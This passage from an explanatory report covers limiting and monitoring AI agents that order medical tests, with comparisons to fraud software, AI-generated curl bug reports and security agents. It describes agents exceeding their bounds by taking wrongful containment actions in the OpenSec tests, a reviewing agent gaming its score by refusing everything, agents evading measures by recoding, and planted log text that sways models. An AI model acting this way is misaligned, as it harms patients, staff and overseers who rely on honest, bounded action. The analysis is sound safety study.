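How often people give up therefore matters a lot. The health policy organisation KFF found that in private Medicare plans in 2023, patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of refusals, although about 82% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. The refusals that nobody appealed may have been justified more often, but some were probably wrong. Resubmitting a request under WISeR is easier than making a formal appeal, so more doctors may persist.

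Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so the case for WISeR is that someone needs an incentive to refuse some of them. But reviewers don't have to be paid per refusal. Hanson notes that Medicare pays its regular claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, and a law firm's guide, *CMS Payment Model Navigator*, calls WISeR a departure from laws that generally restrict payment based on coverage decisions.

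### When an ordering agent faces a refusing agent

Both sides of this process may soon use AI. In a paper for a medical informatics policy summit, Kannry, Koski and Toscos (2026) recommend AI to help overworked clinicians submit requests and say AI must never be the sole basis for refusing care. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, note an increase in reports of blanket refusals made with AI. No trial seems to have measured what happens to patients when one agent orders care and another can refuse it, so the following examples are hypothetical.

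Adding an agent biased toward refusing scans may not cancel out the bias of an agent that orders too many. Suppose the ordering agent requests 100 needed scans and 100 needless ones, and the refusing agent rejects 20 of the needed scans and 60 of the needless ones. Patients then get 80 needed scans and 40 needless ones. The refusals help overall only if a needless scan does more than a third as much harm as missing a needed one.

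The ordering agent's developer may then notice that detections have fallen and lower the agent's threshold for ordering. If the agent now requests 250 needless scans, the refusing agent approves 100 of them. Patients get as many needless scans as before the refusing agent was added, and 20 people still miss a scan they needed.

Agents can also get more requests approved by resubmitting them repeatedly. If a rejected request has a 30% chance of approval each time someone rewords it, a doctor who tries once succeeds 30% of the time, and an agent that tries five times succeeds 83% of the time. Approval then depends less on the patient's need than on whether the clinic has an agent. The insurer could accept only resubmissions that include new clinical information, but its own agent could respond by asking for more and more documents.

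The two agents might also agree too readily. If they run on the same model and it overestimates the risk of cancer, the agent meant to refuse needless scans will approve the ones that the ordering agent requests.

A second agent that reviews orders is more promising if its owner scores it on both kinds of mistake. Let H again be the harm of a needless order and B the benefit of a needed one. The owner has independent clinicians judge a random sample of decisions, then deducts H for each needless order the reviewer approved and B for each needed order it refused. If p is the probability that an order is needed, the average deduction is (1 − p)·H for approving it and p·B for refusing it. The reviewer therefore does best by refusing when p is below H/(H + B), the same threshold the ordering agent should use. The sample has to include refused orders, because otherwise the reviewer could avoid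 all deductions by refusing everything.

### Which limits to try first

This ranking puts the likelihood that a limit will work on an agent ahead of the size of its effect on doctors.

| Rank | Limit | Evidence from clinicians | Prospects for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard stops on duplicate and repeat orders, with a quick route to a person | Stopped 92% of duplicates in one comparison, but another trial ended early after delays in treatment | Good, because software enforces them |
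| 2 | Order sets with unneeded tests left unticked | Halved needless daily scans in a randomised trial | Good if the agent uses the order sets |
| 3 | A stewardship team that sees the ordering figures and can change the agent's rules | Feedback with education cut low-value care by 23%, and hospital antibiotic programmes shortened treatment without more deaths | Good, because one change reaches every patient |
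| 4 | Appropriateness rules that send doubtful orders to a person | Warnings alone cut targeted scans by 6% | Fair, if the agent can't edit the facts the rules use |
| 5 | A reviewing agent scored on both wrong approvals and wrong refusals | None for this design; WISeR cut use by 15–20%, but nobody knows how much of that care was needed | Uncertain |
| 6 | Required written reasons | Cut needless antibiotics by 7 percentage points | Poor, unless something checks the reasons |
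| 7 | Comparison with peers | Cut needless antibiotics by 5 percentage points | Poor |

Adopting all these limits at once is risky because each one also blocks some orders that patients need. If three limits each block 5% of needed orders, and their errors are independent, together they block about 14%. It is safer to add one limit at a time and count the needed orders it blocks before adding the next.

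## Monitoring a working agent for drift towards overuse

An agent that orders sensibly in its first month may order too much a year later, because its owner updates it, its equipment changes, or somebody decides the clinic needs more revenue. Nobody seems to have documented such a rise in a working agent. There is evidence from other working systems for two of the likely causes, changed equipment and revenue targets. The rest is inferred from simulations, old records or reasoning alone.

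### Updates after publicised misses

When an agent misses a cancer and the case reaches the newspapers, its owner will probably add a rule or lower a threshold. Overuse seldom attracts blame, so few updates reduce ordering. If six misses lead to six new rules, and each adds 1.5 orders per 100 patients, each rule looks reasonable but together they add nine orders per 100. This upward drift is an inference that no study of a working agent has confirmed.

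*BRIDGE* (2026) examined five collections of model updates that had passed a simple test by scoring better on validation data, and found that between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates brought no real improvement. Repeated updates of this kind can slowly make a model worse, which statisticians call bio-creep. Before adding a rule, an owner should therefore run it on the past year's patients, count the orders it would have added and the misses it would have prevented, and then check it on cases that nobody used to design it.

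### Retraining on the agent's own orders

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die. If doctors believe a wrong prediction of death, they may switch the patient to palliative care. The patient then dies, and the record shows a correct prediction. The researchers changed the labels in real hospital data to imitate this, and repeatedly retrained the model on the altered data.

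The false positive rate started at 20% and kept rising. The area under the curve (AUC), the usual summary of accuracy, stayed flat because the model still ranked patients in roughly the right order while classifying more of them as positive. Refitting on all the data, including records from before the model's launch, slowed the rise. Refitting on only the past year's data was among the worst options. The rise was also slower when doctors sometimes ignored the model.

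For an agent that orders tests, the nearest equivalent is an overdiagnosed cancer, which would appear as a success in the retraining data. We don't know whether this would raise orders as steadily as in the simulation. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) argues mathematically that repeated retraining can instead settle on the factors that affect outcomes independently of the model, even when those factors are weak.

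Retraining can also lead to underuse. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, repeatedly trained language models on medical reports that earlier models had written. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had vanished from the sampled radiology reports, and the rate of false reassurance had tripled to 40%. The later generations saw no human-written reports, a harsher condition than most hospitals would create. Mixing in real records and filtering for quality preserved much more of the variety in the reports.

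*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) described feedback loops in predictive policing but none yet in healthcare. Scotland has since had to plan for one in SPARRA, a tool that shows GPs which patients are at risk of an emergency admission. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, the old version may already have influenced the records used to develop the new one. This could well bias the new version's risk estimates downward, because when a GP prevents an admission, a high-risk patient looks low-risk in the data.

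### Results known only for people who were tested

An agent gets a test result only if somebody orders the test, and doctors may order tests for reasons that aren't in the agent's data. Suppose 1,000 people have a normal electrocardiogram (ECG), and 20 of them have a heart condition that an ECG can't show. Doctors test 100 of the 1,000 because of their pain or blood results, including 18 of the 20 with the condition. A model trained only on the ECGs and test results of these 100 patients will estimate an 18% risk for anyone with a normal ECG. An agent that uses this model and orders a test whenever the estimated risk is above 0.5% would test all 900 remaining people, although their true risk is about 0.2%.

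Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found signs of this in real records. They trained three ECG models on patients who had had cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. Among such patients, the models' AUC for predicting a stent or bypass was 0.740 to 0.770, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among untested patients, their AUC for predicting serious heart events within 30 days was 0.381 to 0.478, so they tended to rank healthier people as higher risk. Part of the gap may come from the change of outcome, because such events are only a rough sign of missed disease. Models trained on the kinds of heart attack that show on an ECG did much better, at 0.680 to 0.709.

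This study of old records shows how an agent could go wrong, but not that one has. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) makes the same point about software that flags low-yield laboratory tests. Developers who check the software only on patients who had the tests may misjudge how it will perform on everyone else.

### Changed models, machines and settings

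In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 trial in which they ran Google's mammography software at 12 London sites without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold on images from 2016. In about the first two weeks, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After they reset the threshold, the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

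Overuse can increase even if the agent doesn't change. In a Scottish screening programme, a software upgrade to the mammography machines roughly tripled the share of women that an AI product would have recalled, while the human readers' recall rate hardly changed. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that whether AI raises or lowers recall seems to depend on where clinics set the threshold and how they settle disagreements, rather than on the algorithm.

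People who read mammograms drift as well. *Changes in recall rate, biopsy rate and cancer detection* reports a recall rate of 3.58% for film mammograms and 4.69% for the digital ones that replaced them. Recalls kept rising after the change, with no significant difference in the number of cancers found.

### Revenue targets

The clearest evidence from deployed software comes from Practice Fusion, an American health-records company that admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The company asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and the manufacturer's marketing department helped design the alert. Between 2014 and 2019, doctors wrote numerous prescriptions after seeing alerts that drug companies had helped design.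 It is unclear how many they would have written without the alerts.

Health Management Associates (HMA), a former hospital chain, set targets for its emergency departments to admit 15–20% of all patients and 50% of those aged 65 or over. The Justice Department said it did so "solely to increase HMA revenue" (Healthcare Finance News). A lawsuit alleged that the chain's software listed tests before a doctor had seen the patient, and that doctors had to order 85% of them (Emergency Medicine News, 2014). The chain agreed to pay over $260 million, but the civil claims remain allegations (Department of Justice, *Former Naples-Based Hospital Chain Will Pay Over $260 Million To Resolve*).

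To meet those admission targets, executives had to threaten to fire doctors, and some of the people they pressured could talk to a lawyer. With an agent, an executive could get the same increase by changing one setting. The owner should therefore log every change to the agent's thresholds and instructions, including who made it and why, and give the people who monitor the agent access to the log. Practice Fusion now needs an independent body's approval before using any sponsored alert, and a hospital could require the same for any change proposed by someone who profits from the orders.

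### What to measure

An owner should track five quantities for each main type of order, each with a measure of missed cases beside it.

| Measure | Formula | Paired measure of missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Order rate | 100 × orders ÷ comparable patients | 1,000 × untested patients found within 90 days to have the condition ÷ comparable patients |
| Yield | Orders with a finding that changed care for the better ÷ orders | Important diagnoses first made elsewhere ÷ all important diagnoses |
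| Management change | Orders after which the care plan changed ÷ orders | Decisions not to order that experts judge wrong ÷ such decisions sampled |
| Follow-on orders | (Further orders within 90 days − number expected without the first order) ÷ first orders | Needed follow-ups that never happened ÷ needed follow-ups |
| Confirmed harm | 1,000 × patients harmed by a needless order or its follow-ups ÷ comparable patients | 1,000 × patients harmed by a missing or late order ÷ comparable patients |

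The pairs matter because an agent can do badly on both measures at once. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals installed to warn of sepsis, raised alerts on 18% of hospital stays at one large centre and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Cutting the number of alerts would have made it miss even more of these patients.

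Orders will rise in a bad flu season whatever the agent does. To keep the patients comparable, the owner can sort them by complaint, age and risk, calculate the order rate in each group, and average the rates, weighting each group by its share of patients at launch. The owner would also do better to measure missed cases as a share of all patients rather than of untested ones, because the untested group changes whenever the agent's behavior changes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, describe a similar problem in which monitoring only untreated patients can cause false alarms.

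Yield and management change are easy to confuse. A clear scan that lets a patient stop a drug changes management even though it finds nothing. A change in management also doesn't always help the patient, as when a surgeon removes a harmless tumour. If management change rises while yield falls, the agent may be causing more unnecessary treatment.

The owner can use the follow-on figure as D in the earlier cascade model to work out R. Follow-on orders can cost far more than the first one. Kim and Fendrick (2025), in *Projected Savings From Reducing Low-Value Services in Medicare*, cite a study in which each dollar spent on low-value prostate blood tests led to another $6 of related care. Harm is the hardest of the five to count. As *Adverse Events and Hospital-Acquired Conditions Associated With Potential Low-Value Care* acknowledges, it is unclear how much later harm to attribute to the first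 test, so clinicians will have to judge individual cases.

### What insurance claims can and can't show

Most of the ready-made overuse measures a hospital might buy are based on insurance claims. *Measuring Health Care Quality and Value* (Schwartz, 2015) describes how Schwartz and his colleagues built 26 of them for Medicare. They chose services that expert bodies had called low-value and that could be recognised in claims, then turned each into a rule based on procedure codes, diagnoses, dates and ages.

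Each rule has a loose and a strict version. For back scans, the loose version counts any scan with a diagnosis of low back pain. The strict version counts only scans within six weeks of the first such diagnosis, and excludes patients whose claim lists cancer, injury, fever, weight loss or other warning signs. In 2009, the loose version counted 12.4 scans per 100 people and the strict version 4.5. Across all 26 measures, the loose versions counted 80 low-value services per 100 people and the strict versions 33. The share of people who got at least one was 42% under the loose versions and 25% under the strict ones.

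Claims rarely show why a doctor ordered something. Schwartz left out scans for pulmonary embolism because claims don't show how likely a clot seemed beforehand. *Developing indicators for measuring low-value care* checked 824 Choosing Wisely recommendations and found that only 17 could be measured in hospital claims.

The measures also misclassify individual orders. *Trends in Low-Value Health Service Use and Spending* cites a comparison with medical records in which similar measures had a median sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 88%. If 100 of an agent's 1,000 orders were low-value, a measure with those rates would correctly flag 80 of them and wrongly flag 108 of the other 900. Such a measure can show a trend but is a poor basis for cancelling a particular order.

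Kim and Fendrick warn that doctors can get around claims rules by recoding, for example by recording a head scan for fainting as a scan for a fall. An agent that writes its own diagnosis codes could learn to do this too. Regions with more of one kind of low-value care tended to have more of most other kinds, which suggests that a few measures can stand in for overuse generally. But that pattern was among human doctors, and an agent trained to do well on 26 measures may improve only on those.

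### Six months of rising orders

The following numbers are invented. A clinic's agent starts with 20 orders per 100 patients, 2.0 of which produce a useful finding.

| Month | Orders per 100 patients | Useful findings per 100 patients | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 20 | 2.0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 21 | 2.0 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 23 | 2.0 | 8.7% |
| 3 | 24 | 2.0 | 8.3% |
| 4 | 26 | 2.1 | 8.1% |
| 5 | 27 | 2.1 | 7.8% |
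| 6 | 29 | 2.1 | 7.2% |

The nine added orders produce only 0.1 of a useful finding, a yield of about 1.1%, so they are worth placing only if one useful finding justifies 89 needless orders. A manager who sees only that useful findings have risen slightly and that the overall yield is 7.2% may not worry.

The 1.1% yield from the added orders is uncertain because it rests on a difference of one finding. In a clinic with 1,000 patients a month, there were 21 findings in month 6 compared with 20 at launch. Allowing for chance, the true difference could range from about 12 fewer findings to 14 more, and 14 more findings from 90 added orders would be a better yield than the original 10%. It is therefore much more certain that orders rose than that the added orders were useless.

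### A control chart

A control chart plots a measure each month against limits that it should seldom cross by chance. If each patient gets at most one order of the type in question, the limits are

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the rate at launch and n is the number of patients that month. With p at 20%, the upper limit and the month in which the example would cross it are:

| Patients per month | Upper limit, orders per 100 | First month above the limit |
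|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32.0 | None |
| 400 | 26.0 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23.8 | 3 |
| 2,500 | 22.4 | 2 |

Chance will shift these dates a little. To have a 90% chance of flagging a month with 29 orders per 100 patients, the clinic needs about 390 patients that month. To have the same chance of flagging the fall in yield from 10% to 7.2%, it needs about 2,000 orders, or 6,900 patients. To flag a doubling of missed cases from 2 to 4 per 1,000, it needs about 11,500 patients, which takes nearly a year at 1,000 patients a month. A small clinic will therefore notice extra orders long before it notices extra misses, and it should pool its figures with other clinics that use the same agent.

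The baseline should stay fixed at the launch rate. If the clinic with 400 patients a month compared each month with the average of the previous three, the chart would never flag anything in this example, because the baseline would rise along with the orders.

The formula also assumes that months differ only by chance. Kelly and Wilson's London trial found that both the human readers and the AI varied markedly from week to week, so calculating the normal spread from past months is safer. Even when nothing is wrong, 50 charts will together produce a false alarm about every seven months.

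### Withholding optional orders at random

The surest way to learn whether the added orders help is to place only some of them. The owner keeps the launch version of the agent running in the background. When the current version proposes an order that the launch version would not have placed, ordinary software randomly places or withholds it. People in both groups then get the same follow-up, so the owner also learns what happens to those who were not tested.

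At the invented clinic, this would cover about 1,080 orders a year, and the software would withhold 540 of them. At a yield of 1.1%, about six of the withheld orders would have produced a useful result. If none of the 540 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 0.6%. Several clinics would need to take part to rule out a rarer harm.

Withholding a test that an agent has recommended can be ethical if informed clinicians disagree about whether the test is worth doing. Tests for conditions that kill quickly should therefore not be withheld, nor should any test for a patient with warning signs. An ethics committee should approve the plan and decide what consent patients must give, and a clinician should be able to release a withheld order at any time. For some tests, the software could hold the order for two weeks and place it only if the symptoms persist, which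 many patients will find easier to accept.

Adam and colleagues doubt that clinics would accept randomisation, because two similar patients might get different advice and doctors would lose trust in the model. That is a real drawback, but similar patients are also treated differently depending on whether they come in before or after an update, and nobody learns anything from it. The Swedish mammography trial randomised more than 100,000 women, so open, large-scale randomisation is evidently possible.

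### Expert review and fixed cases

Where randomising is impractical, clinicians can review a random sample of the agent's decisions each month. The sample should include decisions not to order, and the review should be blinded in the same way as in testing before launch. If reviewers judge 20 of 100 sampled orders unnecessary, the true share could be from 13% to 29%, so it makes sense to draw most of the sample from types of order that are becoming more frequent.

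The owner should also rerun the private test cases every month and after every update. If the agent orders more on these cases than it did before, the agent has changed. If it orders more only in the clinic, the cause is more likely to be a change in the patients, the equipment or how staff fill in the records.

### When to narrow, restore or stop

The owner should write these rules before launch, when nobody yet depends on the agent. The numbers are suggestions.

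| What happens | What the owner does |
|---|---|
| An order type crosses its upper limit in one month | Pauses all updates and investigates within a week |
| It stays above the limit for a second month, or reviewers judge more than a fifth of sampled orders unnecessary | Narrows authority, so that the agent may only propose orders of that type |
| Orders rise on the fixed cases, or soon after an update | Restores the last version that passed |
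| Missed cases cross their limit | Restores the last version, or removes the newest restriction if that caused the misses |
| Reviewers confirm two serious harms from needless orders in a quarter, the restored version also fails, or the monitoring data stops arriving | Stops the agent |

In the example with 400 patients a month, the clinic would investigate in month 5 and narrow the agent's authority in month 6. Somebody whose budget doesn't depend on the orders should have the power to take each step.

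Restoring an earlier version requires an exact copy of the model, its instructions and its settings, which can be hard to get. SPARRA's developers had to retrain their new version outside the secure system where they had built it, and could not match the original training exactly. A hospital that rents its model from a vendor should have a contract that keeps the old version available. The hospital also needs a plan for who takes over the agent's pending orders and follow-ups, because stopping the agent abruptly could leave patients waiting for results that nobody reads.

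### How hard it is to withdraw an established service

Kim and Fendrick found that Medicare spent $3.6 billion a year on 47 low-value services between 2018 and 2020, and patients paid another $800 million a year. More than half of the total went to five services that the official US panel on preventive care recommends against. The government has had the legal power to stop paying for such services since 2010.

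*Trends in Low-Value Health Service Use and Spending* found that use of low-value care and spending on it fell only marginally between 2014 and 2018. Changing how doctors are paid helped slightly. Medicare's Pioneer programme let groups of doctors and hospitals keep part of any savings they made. In the programme's first year, these groups cut the volume of low-value care by 1.9% and spending on it by 4.5% relative to other providers, according to MedPAC (2017), which advises Congress on Medicare.

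An agent's owner can switch off a type of order in a minute, but by the time the owner decides to, a clinic may have hired staff to do the scans and come to rely on the income. It is easier to have the agent's authority to place each type of order expire after a fixed period, say 12 months, unless the owner shows from the monitoring data that those orders still do more good than harm.

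## Applying the procedure to fraud, security and software agents

Organisations outside medicine also let software act on what it detects. The state of Michigan used a computer system to automatically accuse people of unemployment fraud. Strangers use AI to look for security flaws in free software and report what they find, or think they have found, to its maintainers. Some companies are starting to let agents disconnect a computer from the network when it seems to be under attack. The table shows how each case fits the procedure.

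| | Michigan's fraud software | Flaw reports to the curl project | Agents that respond to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection proxy | Fraud findings and the fines they brought in | Flaws reported, with a reward for each confirmed one | Attacks found and contained |
| Who bears the cost of false positives | People who have lost their jobs | Maintainers | Staff and customers who lose access |
| Follow-on actions | Fines, seized property, appeals, a lawsuit | Investigation, repair, public notice, updates worldwide | Outages, investigations, restoring access |
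| Step most likely to catch the problem | Testing, and approval of each accusation | Auditing the score | Testing, and limits on authority |

### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. When a claimant's details conflicted with other records, the software could send a questionnaire, classify the case as fraud and impose a penalty of four times the disputed benefits, plus interest. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the system's fraud findings, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

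By mid-2015 MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of them and found that the system had been wrong 93% of the time. That figure shouldn't be applied to all 53,633 cases, because the state began with those that the computer had decided alone. It had reviewed more than 20,000 of these by the end of 2016, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Similarly, only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. But Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) adds that many people couldn't appeal in time because the agency hadn't notified them properly.

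MiDAS was wrong in 93% of its fraud accusations, so it made about 13 false accusations for each correct one. Under the threshold rule, that is justified only if the benefit of catching one fraud exceeds the harm of 13 false accusations, each of which brings a fine for someone who may have no income. A committee would probably not have agreed to this if asked.

In January 2024 a court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). It covered about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. The state had falsely accused many times that number of people.

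MiDAS followed rules and did not learn from a score, so the proxy in the table is an inference about how the agency that owned it would have judged it. The agency's financial incentive is clearer, because the fines went into a fund that the legislature later used to balance the state budget, according to Boing Boing (2016). The agency therefore had little reason to investigate a rise in accusations, just as a hospital that earns money from each scan has little reason to investigate a rise in scans.

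Staff could have exposed the problem by checking 20 of the computer's decisions by hand before anyone received a letter. They would have found about 19 errors. Sorting the orders by harm would also have helped. A fraud finding does serious damage, is hard to undo and can usually wait a week, so the software should only have proposed it, not issued it. The agency eventually required employees to review findings before it issued them.

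Michigan later had the opposite problem. During the pandemic it paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims, and one of its fraud-detection tools was off for part of that time, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims*. Investigations then piled up, with about 800,000 open in December 2022. The agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of them (Michigan Capitol Confidential). An investigation can therefore leave a claimant without money for months even if it ends in their favour, so a supervisor should count it as an order that can itself do harm.

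### Reports of flaws in curl

Curl is free software that transfers data over networks, and many other programs include it. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has about thirty billion installations. A small team checks every report of a possible security flaw.

From 2019, curl offered a cash bounty for each vulnerability its team confirmed, and it paid more than $100,000 in total for 87 of them. For years, over 15% of reports were valid, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", meaning plausible text from a language model about a flaw that didn't exist. Many of the other invalid reports probably came from people whom an AI had misled in less obvious ways.

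The audit formula explains why people sent them. A reporter gains by submitting whenever p > c/r, where p is the chance that the flaw is real, r is the reward and c is the cost of writing the report. The average reward was about $1,150. If AI reduces the cost of a report to $1, a report is worth sending whenever the flaw has more than a 0.09% chance of being real. The reporter doesn't count the hours that maintainers spend disproving false reports.

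Stenberg first tried to filter out the bad reports. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it (LWN). He also banned people, but they could open new accounts. He considered an entry fee, which would have raised c, but decided that international payments would be a burden and that a fee would put off some people with real findings. Instead he reduced r to zero by ending the bounty on 31 January 2026.

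Reports dropped off for a few weeks, then rose to more than one a day by late spring, twice the 2025 rate. Their quality improved too, with 15–16% confirmed by April, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Ending the bounty may have helped, but better AI tools probably explain more of the improvement, since maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox and other large projects noticed the same trend.

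The team's workload grew even though the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities tripled, from 5% in 2025 to 15%. It now gets seven reports a week, twice as many as in 2025. About one of these is a vulnerability and six are not, compared with about three a week that were not in 2025. In July the team stopped accepting reports for a month to recover. Since 26 October it has asked people to post all but the most serious flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess them.

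Many of the new findings are real. Curl's October release alone fixed 22 vulnerabilities (Stenberg), a quarter as many as the bounty had paid for in almost seven years. An Anthropic researcher using the company's AI scanner found the most serious one, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. Stenberg thinks a successful attack would be very difficult, but the team still brought the release forward by two weeks. A project that had reacted to the slop of 2025 by refusing all AI-assisted reports would have missed this flaw.

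The same pattern appears on a larger scale. By 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the flaws that Anthropic's models had found in open-source software and confirmed 94.2% as real (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 629, or about 12%. Repairs take time, so this share should rise. The models also tend to overstate severity. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. An agent that uses such ratings to set its own priorities will treat too many flaws as urgent.

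Each confirmed vulnerability also creates more work. The project publishes it under a CVE number, a public identifier, and security teams around the world check their systems and install updates. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large American power company whose scanner had flagged an old copy of curl's library on a Windows computer. The company wanted help upgrading it, but another program had installed that copy, and replacing it could have crashed that program. New CVEs also lead to more reports, because researchers immediately use their AI tools to look for similar mistakes.

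### Agents that isolate machines and block accounts

Company security teams watch computer logs for signs of attack. Software raises alerts, and an analyst decides whether to disconnect a machine, block a website or reset an account. Agents can now do all of this themselves.

Counting the attacks found would be a bad way to choose between security systems. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared several in a simulated company with 200 staff. Simple rules that match known bad patterns found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. A method that combined weak signals and gave less weight to common ones found 63%, with 11 false alarms a day. The simple rules would score higher on detection, although no team could read all their alerts.

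When the simulated system could also contain threats automatically, it took about 16 actions a day, 2 of them wrongful. A stricter policy took 14, 1.3 of them wrongful. The stricter policy therefore avoided 0.7 wrongful actions a day but gave up 1.3 rightful ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrongful action does at least about twice as much harm as a missed one.

Language models did worse when they made the decisions themselves. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated attacks each, giving them tools to search logs, isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. The models took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 82.5% of the attacks. Whenever they acted, they identified the real threat, but they also acted against uninvolved machines and accounts. GPT-5.2 typically began acting at the fourth of 15 steps. *Frontier security agents lack restraint* (Barnes,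 2026) describes a later test of eight models, in which the share of attacks with at least one wrong containment action ranged from 45% to 97.5%.

These percentages count every attack with at least one mistake, so they make the models look worse than the rate per action would. In the first test, there were roughly 0.4 wrong actions for each correct one. But every case contained a real attack, and a normal working day has far more false alarms than attacks, so the test can't show how often the models would disconnect machines on such a day.

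Models that checked the evidence could still act wrongly. In the later test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked trusted evidence about the target before 72.2% of its containment actions, more often than any other model, but it still took a wrong action in 92.5% of attacks.

The audit would reveal a flaw in OpenSec's own score. A correct containment adds 1 point, a wrong one subtracts 0.5 and each step subtracts 0.1, so an agent should act when it is more than 40% sure. But the total deduction for wrong actions is capped. Once an agent reaches the cap, a further mistake loses only the 0.1 for the step, so acting raises its expected score whenever it is more than 10% sure. The models hadn't been trained on this score, so it doesn't explain their behaviour, but training a new model on it could produce the same behaviour. Barnes warns against using the total score alone to decide whether an agent is ready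 for use.

There is little evidence from working systems. Microsoft's threat detection agent reaches 80.1% precision across tens of thousands of customers, according to TinyFish, so about one alert in five is false. Because people handle these alerts, a false one does less harm than a needless block. Nobody seems to have published an average cost for a needless block, and it must vary enormously. Isolating one laptop wastes one person's morning, whereas a 2010 update caused McAfee's antivirus software to quarantine an essential Windows file as a virus, which disabled computers in offices and hospitals in several countries.

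Security agents can also do too little. In Canale's simulation, a language model that screened alerts removed 90% of the false positives it saw but also dismissed 31–44% of the attacks. As with medical orders, limits on the model work best when they are enforced outside it. The model became much safer when ordinary software sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when it was very confident. With that arrangement, the system detected 61% of attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks it had to judge, though it dismissed four in a second set of simulations.

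### Where the medical comparison breaks down

Overdiagnosis means making a true finding that would never have mattered. Most of Michigan's errors were instead false positives, because the people it accused had not committed fraud. A careful check of each case could reveal these errors.

Software does have an equivalent, a real flaw that no attacker could reach or no user would ever trigger. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan in May with Anthropic's Mythos model that reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. The curl team accepted one. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and the fourth was a real bug but not a security risk. The team also fixed a flaw that could appear only if a site's name began with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow, but refused to give it a CVE number. The reporter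 appealed, and in June MITRE, which settles such disputes, sided with the team (Stenberg). Stenberg complains that AI tools now find flaws by combining options in ways nobody would use, and argues that publishing these as vulnerabilities protects no users and makes work for the whole world. Anthropic's 94.2% includes such findings if the reviewing firm judged the bug to be real, as well as duplicates of flaws already reported.

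Even so, the comparison with cancer is loose. A doctor usually can't tell which small tumour is harmless, whereas a maintainer can often work out whether an attacker could reach a flaw. Repairing a harmless flaw is also much less drastic than surgery. But an unreachable flaw can become reachable when a programmer changes the code around it, so it may be sensible to repair it without publishing a warning.

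A second difference is that attackers, unlike diseases, adapt to an agent's thresholds. A thief who knows that an agency investigates claims above $5,000 will claim $4,900. A hospital can safely publish a medical agent's thresholds, but for fraud and security it is better to show the exact values only to auditors and to investigate a few random cases below the threshold, which also shows what the agent is missing.

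Attackers can also plant text that the agent will read. In Canale's simulation, cover stories planted in the logs made the model dismiss more attacks. Attackers can cause overuse as well, by planting evidence that tricks an agent into blocking its owner's machines. In OpenSec, the most effective kind of planted instruction influenced the models' actions in 15–25% of attacks. Past accuracy is therefore a weaker guide here than in medicine. Canale's full system found only 17% of attacks of types not used to tune it.

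Consent also differs in fraud detection. A patient bears most of the harm of a needless test and gets most of the benefit of a useful one, so the patient can help choose the threshold. A person falsely accused of fraud gets almost none of the benefit of catching real thieves, so the agency needs someone to represent the accused when it sets H and B.

Finally, some security actions can be undone in seconds, but an agent should take them on weak suspicion only while somebody is on duty to reverse its mistakes. Suppose that isolating a laptop under attack saves the equivalent of 1,000 minutes of work. If an analyst reviews each isolation within 10 minutes, a needless one loses 10 minutes of work, and the agent should isolate the laptop when the probability of an attack is above 10/(10 + 1,000), or about 1%. If nobody reviews it until the next morning, 900 minutes later, the threshold rises to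 47%.

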